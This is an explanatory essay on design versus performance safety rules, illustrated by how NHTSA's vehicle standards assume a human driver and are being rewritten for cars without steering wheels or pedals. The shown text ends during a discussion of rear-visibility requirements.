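# Design rules and performance rules for fast-changing AI systems: lessons from driverless cars and medical devices

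## What a safety rule can require

A safety regulation is a legally binding command that aims to prevent harm, and its writers have to decide what to require. For example, a building code could require fire doors to be solid oak at least 45 millimetres thick, or it could allow any material as long as the door holds back a fire for an hour in a test furnace. A steel door that would last two hours is illegal under the first rule but legal under the second. The choice between the rules hardly matters until somebody invents a better door than the oak one, so it matters most for products that change faster than the rules about them.

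In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the safety standards for new vehicles, and a statute requires those standards to be objective. Many of them assume a human driver, and the agency is now rewriting them for cars without steering wheels or pedals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and, unlike NHTSA, reviews many products before they can be sold. Some of those devices contain software that the maker expects to keep changing after sale. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, changes even faster. Lawmakers have little experience regulating it, and proposals range from mandatory technical mechanisms to a general duty to assess and manage risk.

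### Four kinds of rule

The oak requirement is a design rule, which regulators also call a prescriptive rule. It requires a particular device, material or method, and an inspector can enforce it with a tape measure. The one-hour requirement is a performance rule. It requires a product to reach a stated result in a stated test, by any method. To run that test, someone needs a furnace and has to decide how hot to run it and when a door has failed.

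Both of those rules regulate the door, but people care about whether a fire injures anyone. An outcome rule limits the harm or risk a product causes in real use, however it performed in a test. For example, it might make the building's owner pay for every injury from a fire that spreads between rooms. A management rule instead regulates conduct, by requiring a company to find its own risks, plan against them, and show that it follows the plan. The building's owner would have to survey the building for fire hazards, decide which doors need to resist fire, train the staff, check the doors on a schedule, and keep records that an auditor can read.

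Now suppose a porter props the door open with a wedge. The door would no longer stop a fire, but the owner has broken neither the design rule nor the performance rule, because the door is still 45 millimetres of oak, or still a model that survived the furnace. Under a management rule, the wedge is a breach if the owner's plan covers wedges and somebody checks the corridor. Under an outcome rule, the owner faces no consequences until there is a fire, when they may be ruinous. A regulator could add a design rule requiring doors that close themselves, but would have to think of the wedge first.

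### Means, ends and the causal chain

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (National Academies, 2018, chapter 2) classifies rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one link in the chain of causes that leads to harm ("micro") or the final harm itself ("macro"). Combining these two distinctions gives four types of rule, which correspond to the four rules for the door.

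| Kind of rule | Commands | Addresses | Committee's name | Some of the committee's examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | a means | one link | micro-means | install a particular type of valve; build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel |
| Performance | an end | one link | micro-ends | pass a test for shock resistance; keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a limit |
| Management | a means | the final harm | macro-means | analyse threats and risks; run a safety program and revise it at intervals |
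| Outcome | an end | the final harm | macro-ends | keep the workplace free from recognized hazards; avoid a transportation accident |

Management rules let a firm choose its own valves, but not its own way of deciding about them. The National Academies committee points out that these rules "literally tell firms how to manage themselves", including the risk analysis, the written plan and the audit. In that sense they are as prescriptive as the oak requirement, although companies often welcome them as the flexible alternative to prescription.

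Everyday usage blurs these categories. The committee's list of common labels puts "performance-based regulation" in two different cells, once for rules that set a test result and once for rules that require a management system. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), a short account of the report, treats the second use as a mislabelling. An official who promises "performance-based" rules may therefore mean either kind, and it is worth finding out which. The management cell also includes regulation by safety case, in which a company must present a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system is safe enough for a stated use.

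The distinction between a rule that targets one link and a rule that targets the final harm is less sharp than the table suggests, because it depends on what you think the rule is for. The committee's example of a macro-level rule is NHTSA's fuel economy standard, which requires a carmaker's whole fleet to reach a certain average but leaves weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the company. The example works if the goal is fuel economy, but if the goal is a cooler climate, the fleet average is one link among many. There is less room for argument about crash safety. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the numbered rules that every new vehicle must meet, cover factors such as lighting, stability, braking and occupant protection, and each targets one factor almost in isolation. None of them requires the car as a whole to be safe. That was a sensible division of labour for most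 of a century, since states licensed drivers and drivers were responsible for operating the car safely.

One standard can also contain both design and performance rules. The federal brake standard for cars requires a control that a driver works by hand or foot, which is a design rule, and sets a maximum stopping distance, which is a performance rule. NHTSA could therefore propose to drop the control requirement for cars that no human will ever drive and keep the stopping distance, as it announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

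Outcome rules hardly look like regulation, because a company learns whether it has complied only after something has gone wrong. They work by making companies fear having to pay for harm. The committee gives the example of maintenance staff putting a sign on a wet floor, which the prospect of liability can bring about just as a design rule requiring signs would. US law has several outcome rules, including employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards and offshore operators' liability for oil spills. But the fear of liability may be too weak to prevent accidents. A firm may not believe an accident will happen, or may know that bankruptcy caps what it can lose. And for a large enough catastrophe, no payment afterwards is an acceptable substitute for prevention.

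Management rules suit cases where a regulator cannot measure results directly and does not know enough about the hazards to list the remedies. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, found such rules in Australian workplace safety, American mines and British railways, where they seem to have arisen independently. The regulator still needs people who can judge whether a plan is good or merely well formatted. Perhaps for that reason, agencies seldom rely on management rules alone. The National Academies committee observed that agencies tend to combine them with narrower rules aimed at specific sources of risk.

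Design rules and performance rules can each be precise or vague. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) gives two performance rules for plants beside a railway line. One requires the railway to control vegetation so that it "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility". The other requires that the vegetation stay at least three feet from the track. Both leave the method open, but an inspector needs only a ruler to check the second. Design rules vary in the same way, from "45 millimetres of solid oak" to "a stout door of suitable hardwood". Much of the quarrel between principle-based and rule-based regulation of AI is about how precise the rules should be.

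Vague performance rules are very old. The Code of Hammurabi required a builder to make the walls of a house solid. According to a Mercatus Center paper, people at the Federal Aviation Administration used to say that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." Nobody could object to that standard, but it is too vague for anyone to tell in advance whether they have complied.

### The case for performance rules

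Most economists instinctively prefer the one-hour rule to the oak rule, and their usual arguments are about cost and innovation. Coglianese and colleagues collected these arguments at a 2002 Harvard workshop for researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies. Their article mainly records the judgements of experienced people who spoke without attribution, which are useful but are not data.

The cost argument for performance rules has four premises. Firms can reach the required result in more than one way. These ways differ in price, and the cheapest for one firm may not be the cheapest for another. Each firm knows its own plant and products better than the agency does. A firm with a free choice will take the cheapest way that meets the rule. If all four are true, the public gets the same protection for less money.

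A performance rule gives "the same protection" only if the result it requires captures everything the public was getting from the oak. The argument for performance rules is also weaker when there is really only one way to comply. A rule about the performance of a single pump leaves a firm little to decide, and Coglianese and colleagues cite Stephen Breyer's observation, made before he joined the Supreme Court, that regulators sometimes write performance specifications that only one design of machine could meet. Similarly, a rule that nominally allows any method becomes a design rule in practice when the agency lets firms predict performance by computer simulation but insists on approving the simulation.

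A design rule ties firms to the technology known when it was written, so a firm with something better needs a waiver or a new rule. A performance rule allows the better product as soon as it passes the test. This argument from innovation is the strongest one for performance rules for any fast-changing product, but it assumes, though advocates seldom say so, that the old test still measures the right thing when applied to the new product. An hour in the furnace may be a good test of an oak door, but a door of some new plastic could survive the hour while giving off a poison that oak never did, and nobody would have tested for it. One participant at the workshop said more generally that a firm free to choose its own path may create new risks, even larger ones, while meeting the standard.

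Performance rules also do little to encourage innovation beyond the required level. If the rule requires a door to last an hour, a maker gains nothing under it from a door that lasts two, just as a maker gains nothing under the oak rule from using thicker oak. Taxes and tradable permits encourage such innovation better, since every further reduction in risk or pollution saves the firm money. It is reasonable to claim only that performance rules allow new technology and reward cheaper ways of meeting the requirement.

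A less familiar argument for performance rules is that writing them makes regulators think about how much safety to require. A regulator who writes "one hour" has to ask why not half an hour or two, but could write "45 millimetres of oak" without working out how many minutes of safety that provides. Several workshop participants noted that prescription can be a "fig leaf" over this kind of ignorance. A regulator could also get this benefit by asking how much time is needed and then writing a design rule.

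### The case against them

A performance rule is only as good as the agency's ability to specify, measure and monitor performance. This is easy when an instrument in a chimney can read emissions continuously. It is hard for rare disasters such as reactor meltdowns, because there are too few to show which design is safest. The agency has to rely on predictions instead, and a pass mark hides the assumptions behind them. A model of a burning building, for example, needs a figure for the temperature people can tolerate and a guess about what they do when they hear the alarm. It cannot cover every fire, and the building's use may later change or its doors may warp. Coglianese and colleagues report that one participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company that builds its own model tends, in good faith, to read the results in its own favour.

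Even a precise, measurable threshold can be hard to choose well. To set an emissions limit, a regulator needs to know how emissions translate into illness, and that relation is often poorly understood. The hour in the furnace raises much the same problem because it is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome the regulator cares about. Design rules have the same problem at an earlier stage, when the regulator decides which design to require. The objection is therefore more a reason to avoid false confidence in a number than a reason to require oak.

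Design rules are easier to enforce than performance rules. An inspector can check a required dimension with a cheap tape measure, and the reading is hard to dispute. Inspectors who have spent careers on checklists find it difficult to judge the quality of a facility's performance, and companies dislike giving them that much discretion. Some workshop participants thought this change of habits could take a generation. One argued that an agency that has to monitor every firm's results may end up so involved that it is "essentially running everything again", which would undo much of the benefit of flexibility.

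The cost argument assumed that a company knows, or can cheaply find out, how to reach the result, which may not be true of a small firm. A large manufacturer has a laboratory, but a joiner with four employees may simply want to know what door to make, and would have to pay for research to choose a method of his own. Governments and trade associations respond with codes of practice, which set out voluntary methods that satisfy the rule. These help, but everyone soon treats the methods as compulsory, so the joiner is in effect told to use oak again.

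Coglianese was later more critical of performance rules. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), a summary of his own longer study, he called their supposed superiority "largely theoretical, even conjectural". He argued that the freedom to choose a method is also a freedom to look for ways of cheating, as Volkswagen did when it evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. He also described problems that involve no dishonesty. A firm may meet the letter of the test in whatever way suits its own interests, as a teacher may teach to an exam. A regulator may also set a target for one value and overlook the rest, which Coglianese calls tunnel vision.

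His best example of tunnel vision is the medicine bottle. US regulators required containers that children could not open, and manufacturers supplied containers that adults could not easily open either. Frustrated adults who got an aspirin bottle open left it open, which raised the risk of poisoning that the rule was meant to reduce. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to use the containers. Air bags had a similar problem. The original test used dummies the size of an average man, and bags that passed it endangered children and smaller adults until NHTSA wrote a more sophisticated test. In both cases the manufacturers did exactly what the rule required, and the remedy was a better performance rule. The examples are therefore stronger evidence for writing performance rules more carefully and revising them quickly than for returning to design rules.

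Coglianese concedes that fraud, gaming and tunnel vision can occur under any kind of rule, but he argues that performance rules make some of them more likely. He also rejects a claim that sometimes accompanies the standard argument for performance rules, that their flexibility makes regulation less adversarial. The Environmental Protection Agency has issued many performance rules on emissions, and both businesses and environmental groups have sued over them.

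Nobody has properly measured how these considerations weigh against one another in practice. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the literature and asked both their workshop participants and an international mailing list, but found no systematic study comparing performance rules with the alternatives. Several participants still thought performance rules preferable in the vast majority of cases, though they admitted they had little evidence for it. Twenty years later, the law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Shelley Welton wrote in The Regulatory Review's *OMB Should Promote Evidence-Based Regulatory Design* (2023) that there was still little or no evidence that performance rules work better than design rules. The lack of studies does not prove that the two kinds work equally well, but it does mean that any claim that one is generally better rests on theory.

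Performance rules seem best where an agency can observe actual results, there are many ways to achieve them, and the technology is changing. The workshop suggested that design rules may be better where the stakes are high and existing technology is known to work well. An agency can also require a particular design but let a firm use an alternative if the firm proves that it performs as well. Proving this involves all the measurement difficulties that the design rule was supposed to avoid.

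### Executive Order 12866

In 1993, President Clinton issued Executive Order 12866, which directed US federal agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible, rather than the behaviour firms must adopt. Every president since has kept the order, though it is not a statute and leaves agencies plenty of room to decide what is feasible.

Executive Order 12866 is still in force. President Trump's Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) changed its definition of "agency" to include independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The clause on performance objectives is unchanged in the amended text of *Executive Order 12866* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews draft regulations, still applies the order. OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists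 a proposed rule on student work permits that arrived for review on 20 August 2026.

It is unclear whether the preference for performance objectives still carries much weight. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, OMB's Jeffrey Clark (2025) explained the order to the newly covered agencies and listed ten of its best practices. The list included cost-effectiveness and safeguarding innovation, but not performance objectives. Clark offered it as a partial summary, so the omission does not repeal the preference, but it suggests that OMB is paying more attention to other practices. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) argue in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the administration has left the order in force while changing what it does. Agencies must now repeal ten rules for each new one, and OMB has dropped the usual economic analysis for many deregulatory rules.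 Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi defend cost-benefit analysis and plainly dislike the change, but the directives they describe are a matter of record.

OMB's more detailed advice has also changed. Its 2023 draft of Circular A-4, the manual that agencies use to analyse regulations, described performance standards as "often superior to engineering or design standards". Sitaraman and Welton called this "astonishing" given the lack of evidence, and wanted OMB to tell agencies to compare the options case by case. OMB finished its revision that November, then rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts.

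In practice, Executive Order 12866 constrains vehicle rules even less. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (March 2026) proposed to stop requiring a gear display in cars that have no manual controls. NHTSA considered the proposal under the order and concluded that it was not a "significant regulatory action", so OMB did not review it.

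## How vehicle standards came to assume a human driver

Congress told vehicle regulators to write performance rules 27 years before President Clinton asked the same of federal agencies in general in Executive Order 12866. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act) defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. Yet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has issued under the Act require foot controls, mirrors and a seat for the driver. Regulators sometimes had a reason to require a particular design. More often, they wrote a performance test when every car had a driver, and had no reason to notice that the test depended on one.

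### What the Safety Act requires

The Senate committee that reported on the bill expected the government to concern itself with the "measurable performance of a braking system, but not its design details". It compared the standards to a building code that sets the load a wall must carry and lets the builder choose the materials. A House report added that the Secretary in charge was "not to become directly involved in questions of design". The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted both reports in a 1975 ruling on headlamps, *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*. The court inferred that Congress wanted carmakers to compete over how to reach a safety goal and wanted to avoid "tedious stylistic uniformity".

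The headlamp dispute shows how a design rule can still become part of a safety standard. FMVSS 108, the lighting standard, allowed only round headlamps, 7 or 5¾ inches across. General Motors asked NHTSA to allow rectangular ones. NHTSA had no evidence that either shape was better and agreed, but only for lamps of about 6½ by 4 inches, and only until September 1976. Chrysler objected that fixing the dimensions was a design restriction, which the Safety Act did not permit. The court accepted that it was one "in a sense" but upheld it, reasoning that a standard size was part of headlamp performance. If lamps came in many sizes, small shops would not stock them all, and motorists with a dead headlamp would keep driving while they looked for a replacement.

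Chrysler warned that this reasoning would let NHTSA standardize every part of a car. The court replied that few parts are like headlamps, because most other failures are either harmless or alarming enough to make the driver stop. The distinction is fair, but the court itself saw "room for doubt", and its ruling left NHTSA some freedom to require a design if it could tie that design to a safety result.

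The Safety Act also requires every standard to be practicable, to meet a need for safety, and to be stated in objective terms. The first requirement mainly stops NHTSA from mandating things that are technically or economically out of reach. The third matters most for driverless cars.

Courts partly defined "objective" in a dispute over crash-test dummies. The Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) concerned an early rule on automatic crash protection. NHTSA had admitted that differences between dummies could distort the results. It had promised not to treat a failure in its own test as a violation if the carmaker's properly run test showed a pass and the dummies could explain the difference. The court still struck down the dummy specification, as it recalled in a later case brought by Ford. According to *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*,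 a ruling on a later version of the rule, the dummies were not uniform enough and lacked several characteristics of the human body.

A rule needs more than a number to be objective. The agency must also specify the test equipment closely enough that the same car gets the same result whoever runs the test. Carmakers depend on this because, under self-certification, they declare that a car complies and NHTSA may test it later. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) repeats the demand that any future standard on automated driving have an objective test that manufacturers can use to make sure their vehicles comply.

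The need for repeatable tests probably explains why the standards refer so often to particular parts of the car. A repeatable test needs a fixed point to measure from and a specific control to push or turn. Engineers in the 1960s could use the driver's seat, the brake pedal and the steering wheel because every car had them. A vaguer phrase such as "whatever applies the brakes" would have made the test less objective without helping anyone.

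### Where the driver appears in the text

The regulations define a driver as whoever sits in the vehicle "immediately behind the steering control system". A car without a steering wheel therefore has no driver in this sense, and every provision that mentions a driver becomes hard to apply to it. How much this matters depends on why the provision refers to a driver.

Some provisions require hardware for the driver to use. Under FMVSS 135, the brake standard for light vehicles, the ordinary brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". FMVSS 108 requires a headlamp switch that the driver can work with a simple movement of the hand or foot, and FMVSS 207 requires a seat for the driver. FMVSS 108 also requires turn signals that cancel themselves "by steering wheel rotation", but no standard expressly requires a steering wheel, presumably because nobody thought a carmaker would leave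 one out.

Other provisions assume that the driver is a person who needs to see. FMVSS 111, on rear visibility, states that "the mirror shall provide the driver a view of a level road surface". The visible strip of road must start no more than 10.7 metres behind the driver's eyes and reach 2.4 metres out from the side of the car. A tester may set the eye position to that of a very tall man. Apart from the word "mirror", this is a good performance rule, but it only works if the vehicle has a driver whose eyes are in a known place. FMVSS 103, on defrosting the windshield, and FMVSS 104, on wiping and washing it, both assume that a person needs a clear view through the windshield to operate the vehicle safely, as NHTSA (2026) explains in its proposal to amend them.

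The standards also require vehicles to give the driver information. Under FMVSS 102, the gear positions and the gear selected "shall be displayed in view of the driver". NHTSA explains that drivers who shift to the wrong position, or mistake which gear they are in, can accelerate unintentionally and crash. Other standards require warning lights for faults in the brakes, stability control and tyre pressure monitor, usually in clear view of the driver. Software that shifts the gears does not need a gear display, because it already has the gear position in memory.

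FMVSS 110 mentions the driver only to indicate the left side of the vehicle. Carmakers must attach a placard with tyre information "to the driver's side B-pillar", the post behind the front door. Several crash standards also use the driver to specify a location. FMVSS 201 identifies the pillars by their position relative to the driver's seat, and FMVSS 206 uses the back of that seat to distinguish front doors from rear ones. These references are easy to change because safety does not depend on anyone sitting in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would let carmakers put the placard on the left side of a vehicle that has no driver's side.

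Finally, a test procedure can assume a human driver. FMVSS 126 covers electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from spinning. A tester turns the steering wheel in a set pattern and measures how the car rotates. Any stability system that keeps the car stable enough would pass, but the procedure specifies the input as a "steering wheel angle" in degrees. A car without a steering wheel therefore can't be tested this way, however stable it is.

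This was a reasonable way to write standards for cars that people drove. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes the FMVSS as covering both performance and design, and cites NHTSA's estimate that the standards saved 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019.

### The defrosting test

FMVSS 103 is close to what the Senate committee had in mind. A tester chills the car to about −18 °C, lets frost form on the windshield, and runs the defroster. The defroster must clear 80% of Area C, a central part of the windshield, within 20 minutes and 95% of Area A, a larger part, within 40 minutes. The carmaker can blow hot air, run a current through the glass, or use a method that hasn't been invented yet.

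The procedure comes from SAE, the engineers' society that writes many of the car industry's technical standards. FMVSS 103 still cites the 1964 and 1967 versions and allows carmakers to use either, because they hardly differ. SAE has since changed the targets. Its 2025 version requires a defroster to clear all of Area C and 80% of Area A after 30 minutes, and NHTSA believes carmakers already work to it. Citing the 2025 version would bring FMVSS 103 up to date but would do nothing to solve the problem with driverless cars.

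Clear glass is a good proxy for the driver's view of the road as long as whoever drives the car looks through the windshield. A car that steers by cameras and lasers on its roof could pass the windshield test with ice all over its sensors, or fail it with every sensor clean. The test would still be repeatable, but it would no longer measure anything that affects how well the car drives.

The defrosting test in FMVSS 103 specifies percentages and times without mentioning a driver, so its assumption of a human driver is harder to spot than one in a rule about a foot control, which a search for the word "foot" would find. The assumption becomes clear only when someone asks why the ice has to be cleared. The standard allows any choice of defroster, but it presumes a human driver who needs to see out. In March 2026, NHTSA proposed excluding vehicles without manual controls from the standard entirely.

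### The 2016 letter to Google

In November 2015 Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving car project, asked NHTSA how the company could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google was leaving them out because it feared that passengers would override the software's decisions and make the car less safe. It suggested three ways of reading the word "driver". NHTSA could treat the word as meaningless for such a car, so that provisions mentioning a driver did not apply, treat the software as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position, even if the person in it controlled nothing. Google wanted different readings for different provisions, so that the software would operate the brakes while a passenger saw the warning lights.

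NHTSA's reply, *Google -- compiled response to 12 Nov 15 interp request* (2016), identified the software as the driver. Since no occupant could drive the car, the driver had to be "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) reported that Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called this significant but added that manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met the standards.

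NHTSA pointed out that naming the software as the driver did not settle whether Google's car complied with the standards. The car plainly did not comply with the brake standard, FMVSS 135, which required a foot control, because the software had "neither feet nor hands". Google said that its car would stop safely and meet all the performance requirements, but an agency cannot use an interpretation to contradict the plain words of a regulation, only to clarify them. The table sorts NHTSA's answers on six of the standards described above.

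| Standard | What the text calls for | Could software satisfy the words? | What was still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMVSS 135, brakes | a foot control | No | an amendment |
| FMVSS 108, lighting | a headlamp switch for the driver's hand or foot | No | an amendment and a new test |
| FMVSS 111, rear visibility | a rear view for the driver | In part: the view could go to the software | a test of the sensors |
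| FMVSS 102, gear display | a display in view of the driver | Yes | a way to check compliance |
| FMVSS 110, tyre placard | a placard on the driver's side | Yes, by using the left side | nothing |
| FMVSS 126, stability control | measured steering-wheel angles | No | a new test procedure |

Rear visibility shows why a generous reading of the standards was not enough. NHTSA agreed that the car could send the required view to the software. But the test measures that view from the driver's eyes, and NHTSA wrote that the software's eye position "does not exist". A camera on the bumper also covers a different area from a mirror. Google proposed that the car should comply if its sensors received input at least equivalent to what a driver would see. This was a sensible performance rule in outline, but NHTSA had no procedure for deciding what counted as equivalent. Because it could not check such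 a certification, it would not interpret the standard to allow one. The requirement for objective tests, which had helped to build the assumption of a human driver into the standards, also made that assumption hard to remove.

Some provisions happened to be worded in ways that could fit driverless cars. FMVSS 114 requires a system that keeps the transmission in park until the brake is "depressed". The text does not mention a foot, so NHTSA thought that software might satisfy it, though it wanted more information and eventually a test. FMVSS 135 lets a carmaker either warn the driver about worn brake linings or provide a way to inspect them from outside the car. Google could use the inspection option without anyone having to decide who the driver was. Allowing more than one way to comply seems to be an easy way to protect a rule against this sort of change.

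The letter also covered at least one provision that was barely an obstacle. FMVSS 104 defines a "plan view reference line", which in a car with individual seats can run through the centre of the driver's seat. NHTSA told Google that it could not certify to this provision because a software driver has no seat. Ten years later, NHTSA proposed to delete the definition, saying that the standard never uses the term.

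NHTSA accepted that some requirements might be unnecessary for Google's car, but wrote that Google had not shown this. In several footnotes, it invited the company to reconsider whether the car might ever need a pedal or steering wheel. It offered to consider exemptions in the meantime and amendments in the longer run, and admitted that rulemaking may be too slow to be the first response to a fast-changing technology.

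### Going through the standards one by one

Google had asked about the provisions that troubled it. In March 2016 the Volpe Center, a research centre in the Department of Transportation, released a broader review of the standards. A Transportation Research Board notice, *Review of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) for Automated Vehicles* (2016), describes the review as identifying where the standards might pose challenges to automated vehicles. NHTSA (2018) reprinted the review's summary and list of standards when it asked the public about barriers to testing and certification.

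Most of these difficulties arise when a manufacturer removes the manual controls, not from automation alone. The Congressional Research Service explains that cars in which a person must supervise or be ready to take over can comply with the standards because they need manual controls anyway. Most vehicles that drive themselves without human help have also complied, by keeping a steering wheel and pedals that they do not need.

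NHTSA then paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute and its partners to work out how the standards might read for such vehicles. The results fill four volumes. The first volume of *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (NHTSA, 2020) covered 12 standards, and the third (Chaka, 2025) covered 28. The final volume (Stowe, Kizyma and colleagues, 2025), published that December, covered 23, including the general definitions. These counts overlap because the researchers returned to the brake and stability standards more than once.

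The researchers called their method "technical translation". They looked for words that tied a requirement to manual controls, then suggested wording that would keep "the same basic engineering performance and rigor" without them. The driver, the application of the brakes, the gear position, the controls and the indicators came up repeatedly. Stowe and colleagues concluded that clearer wording would be enough for most of the crash-avoidance standards they covered. Some of their suggestions limit a requirement to vehicles that a human driver can operate.

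Rewording could not fix the brake and stability tests, so the researchers tried two replacement methods on their own test vehicle, and companies developing automated vehicles tried them on theirs. In one method, a script commands the car to perform the manoeuvre, and in the other, a person drives it using substitute controls. For the stability test, they also tried specifying the steering input as the angle of the road wheels or the movement of the steering rack, instead of the angle of the steering wheel. Both methods worked for a representative sample of the official procedures, which is good evidence that the tests do not need a permanent steering wheel or pedal.

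Some tests may also need a human driver because they require driving a car with a known fault. In some FMVSS 135 tests, the tester deliberately disables part of the braking system and then measures the car's stopping distance. A professional test driver will accelerate a car with faulty brakes, but an automated driving system (ADS) would probably detect the fault and keep the car from moving. Stowe and colleagues therefore expect that either the software or the test will have to change, and that NHTSA will need the manufacturer's help to run the test, at least in the near term. This is awkward under self-certification, because NHTSA uses its own tests to check the manufacturer's claim that the car complies. If the software is modified for the test, the car may also behave slightly differently than it would on the road.

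The fourth volume identified other assumptions that have little to do with steering wheels. If the front seats face backwards, the side-impact standard no longer gives clear instructions for positioning the dummies. Rules for wheelchair lifts require sounds that warn a human lift operator, who need not be the driver. Some proposed vehicles can travel equally well in either direction, so the front doors become the rear doors when the vehicle reverses course. The standards refer throughout to front and rear but never define them, so even an instruction to put the tyre placard on the "left" would not fully specify its location.

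Stowe and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fully verified that their options were lawful, and that most of the stakeholders they consulted came from industry rather than public interest groups. They also defined a "regulatory barrier" as one that is unintended and unnecessary. An inventory built this way should be good for finding rules that get in a manufacturer's way, but it is less likely to reveal where drivers supplied protection that no rule had to mention, such as noticing that the windshield had iced over and pulling off the road.

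## Rewriting the standards for vehicles without steering wheels

When the assumption behind a safety rule no longer holds for a new product, a regulator can drop the rule for that product, require the result the old device was meant to achieve, or require a different device. For a car that steers by cameras, for example, the regulator could stop requiring windshield wipers, require the cameras to keep a clear view in the rain, or require a small wiper on each camera. Dropping the rule takes the least work and is the right choice if the danger has gone. Requiring a result means devising a new test. A rule requiring camera wipers would be easy to enforce, but it may soon be outdated if someone builds a camera that sheds water without one.

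NHTSA is using all three methods, and most of its amendments depend on a definition it added to the regulations in 2022. "Manually operated driving controls", or manual controls, are controls that an occupant could use to steer the vehicle or change its speed continuously in real time, even if nobody does. NHTSA maintains that any vehicle with manual controls must still meet every existing requirement, whatever software it carries. A robotaxi with an unused steering wheel would therefore still need a gear display and a brake pedal. A car with no such controls for an occupant counts as having no manual controls, even if a person steers it remotely.

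### Dropping the requirement

On 16 March 2026, NHTSA proposed to exempt vehicles without manual driving controls from the gear display that FMVSS 102 requires. The standard already excuses the display when the ignition is in a position that only starts the vehicle. The amendment would add nine words: "or in a vehicle without manually operated driving controls". Hardly any of the requirement needs to be restated because there is no driver who could mistake the gear.

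The defroster and wiper standards, FMVSS 103 and 104, are a harder case. On the same day, NHTSA proposed to exclude vehicles without manual controls from both. Manufacturers could still fit wipers so that passengers can see out, or show them the camera picture on a screen, but this equipment would not have to pass the old tests. NHTSA predicted lower costs and "no negative impact to vehicle safety". Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, had gone further when NHTSA announced these rulemakings in September 2025, saying that removing such requirements would "enhance safety", though it is hard to see how leaving out wipers would do that.

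An automated driving system (ADS) relies on sensors to detect the road, and ice or mud can cover them as easily as a windshield. In the March notice, NHTSA warned that failure to monitor the sensors and clear obstructions "could constitute a vehicle safety defect". NHTSA's authority over defects is separate from the numbered standards, so it can investigate a vehicle that seems unreasonably dangerous, and oversee a recall, even if the vehicle meets every standard. Many investigations and recalls begin this way, according to a briefing by the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

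A manufacturer that lets its sensors ice over would therefore be taking a legal risk. But it would have no numerical target like the percentages in the defrosting test, and NHTSA would have no test to run before the car reached the road. Sensors would be subject to something closer to an outcome rule, which NHTSA enforces after it finds a problem, than to a performance rule that applies in advance. The proposal would not remove any existing protection for sensors, because the windshield test never covered them.

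NHTSA took the same approach to passengers getting out of the car. A fogged window could hide an approaching cyclist from a passenger about to open a door. NHTSA expects manufacturers to provide a safe way out, by letting passengers see outside or by using the car's sensors to warn them, but it again proposed no test.

### Restating the function

Exclusions alone would not have worked for the 2022 rule on occupant protection, because somebody may still ride in the front left seat of a car without a steering wheel and need protection in a crash. In a conventional car, the driver's frontal air bag is in the steering wheel. NHTSA's 2020 proposal therefore applied the frontal protection requirements for passengers to the traditional driver's position, to protect whoever sits there, as AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Issues Rulemaking for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* describes. Dropping the requirements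 did make sense for vehicles designed to carry nobody, such as a delivery vehicle with only a cargo hold, and the final rule excluded them.

Restating a rule takes more drafting than dropping it, because an exclusion only has to identify the vehicles it covers, while a restated test needs new wording wherever the old one refers to the wheel, the driver's seat or the dummy sitting in it. The 2022 rule amended 13 crashworthiness standards, according to Sidley. In *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sidley warned that the lighting standard, FMVSS 108, might take longer to update than the gear, defroster and wiper standards because it is much longer and more complex. NHTSA proposed amending FMVSS 108 seven months after the others.

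FMVSS 111, which covers mirrors and backup cameras, also needs to be restated, because people behind a car need protection whether or not it has a driver. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on New Study from NHTSA on Rearview Image Requirements* (2026) discusses a recent NHTSA study of how the required camera image helps prevent drivers from backing over people. The current test checks whether the image shows a set of cylinders standing behind the vehicle. For vehicles without human drivers, NHTSA plans to write "functional requirements pertaining to detection of the test cylinders", according to the July 2026 rulemaking agenda summarised in Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

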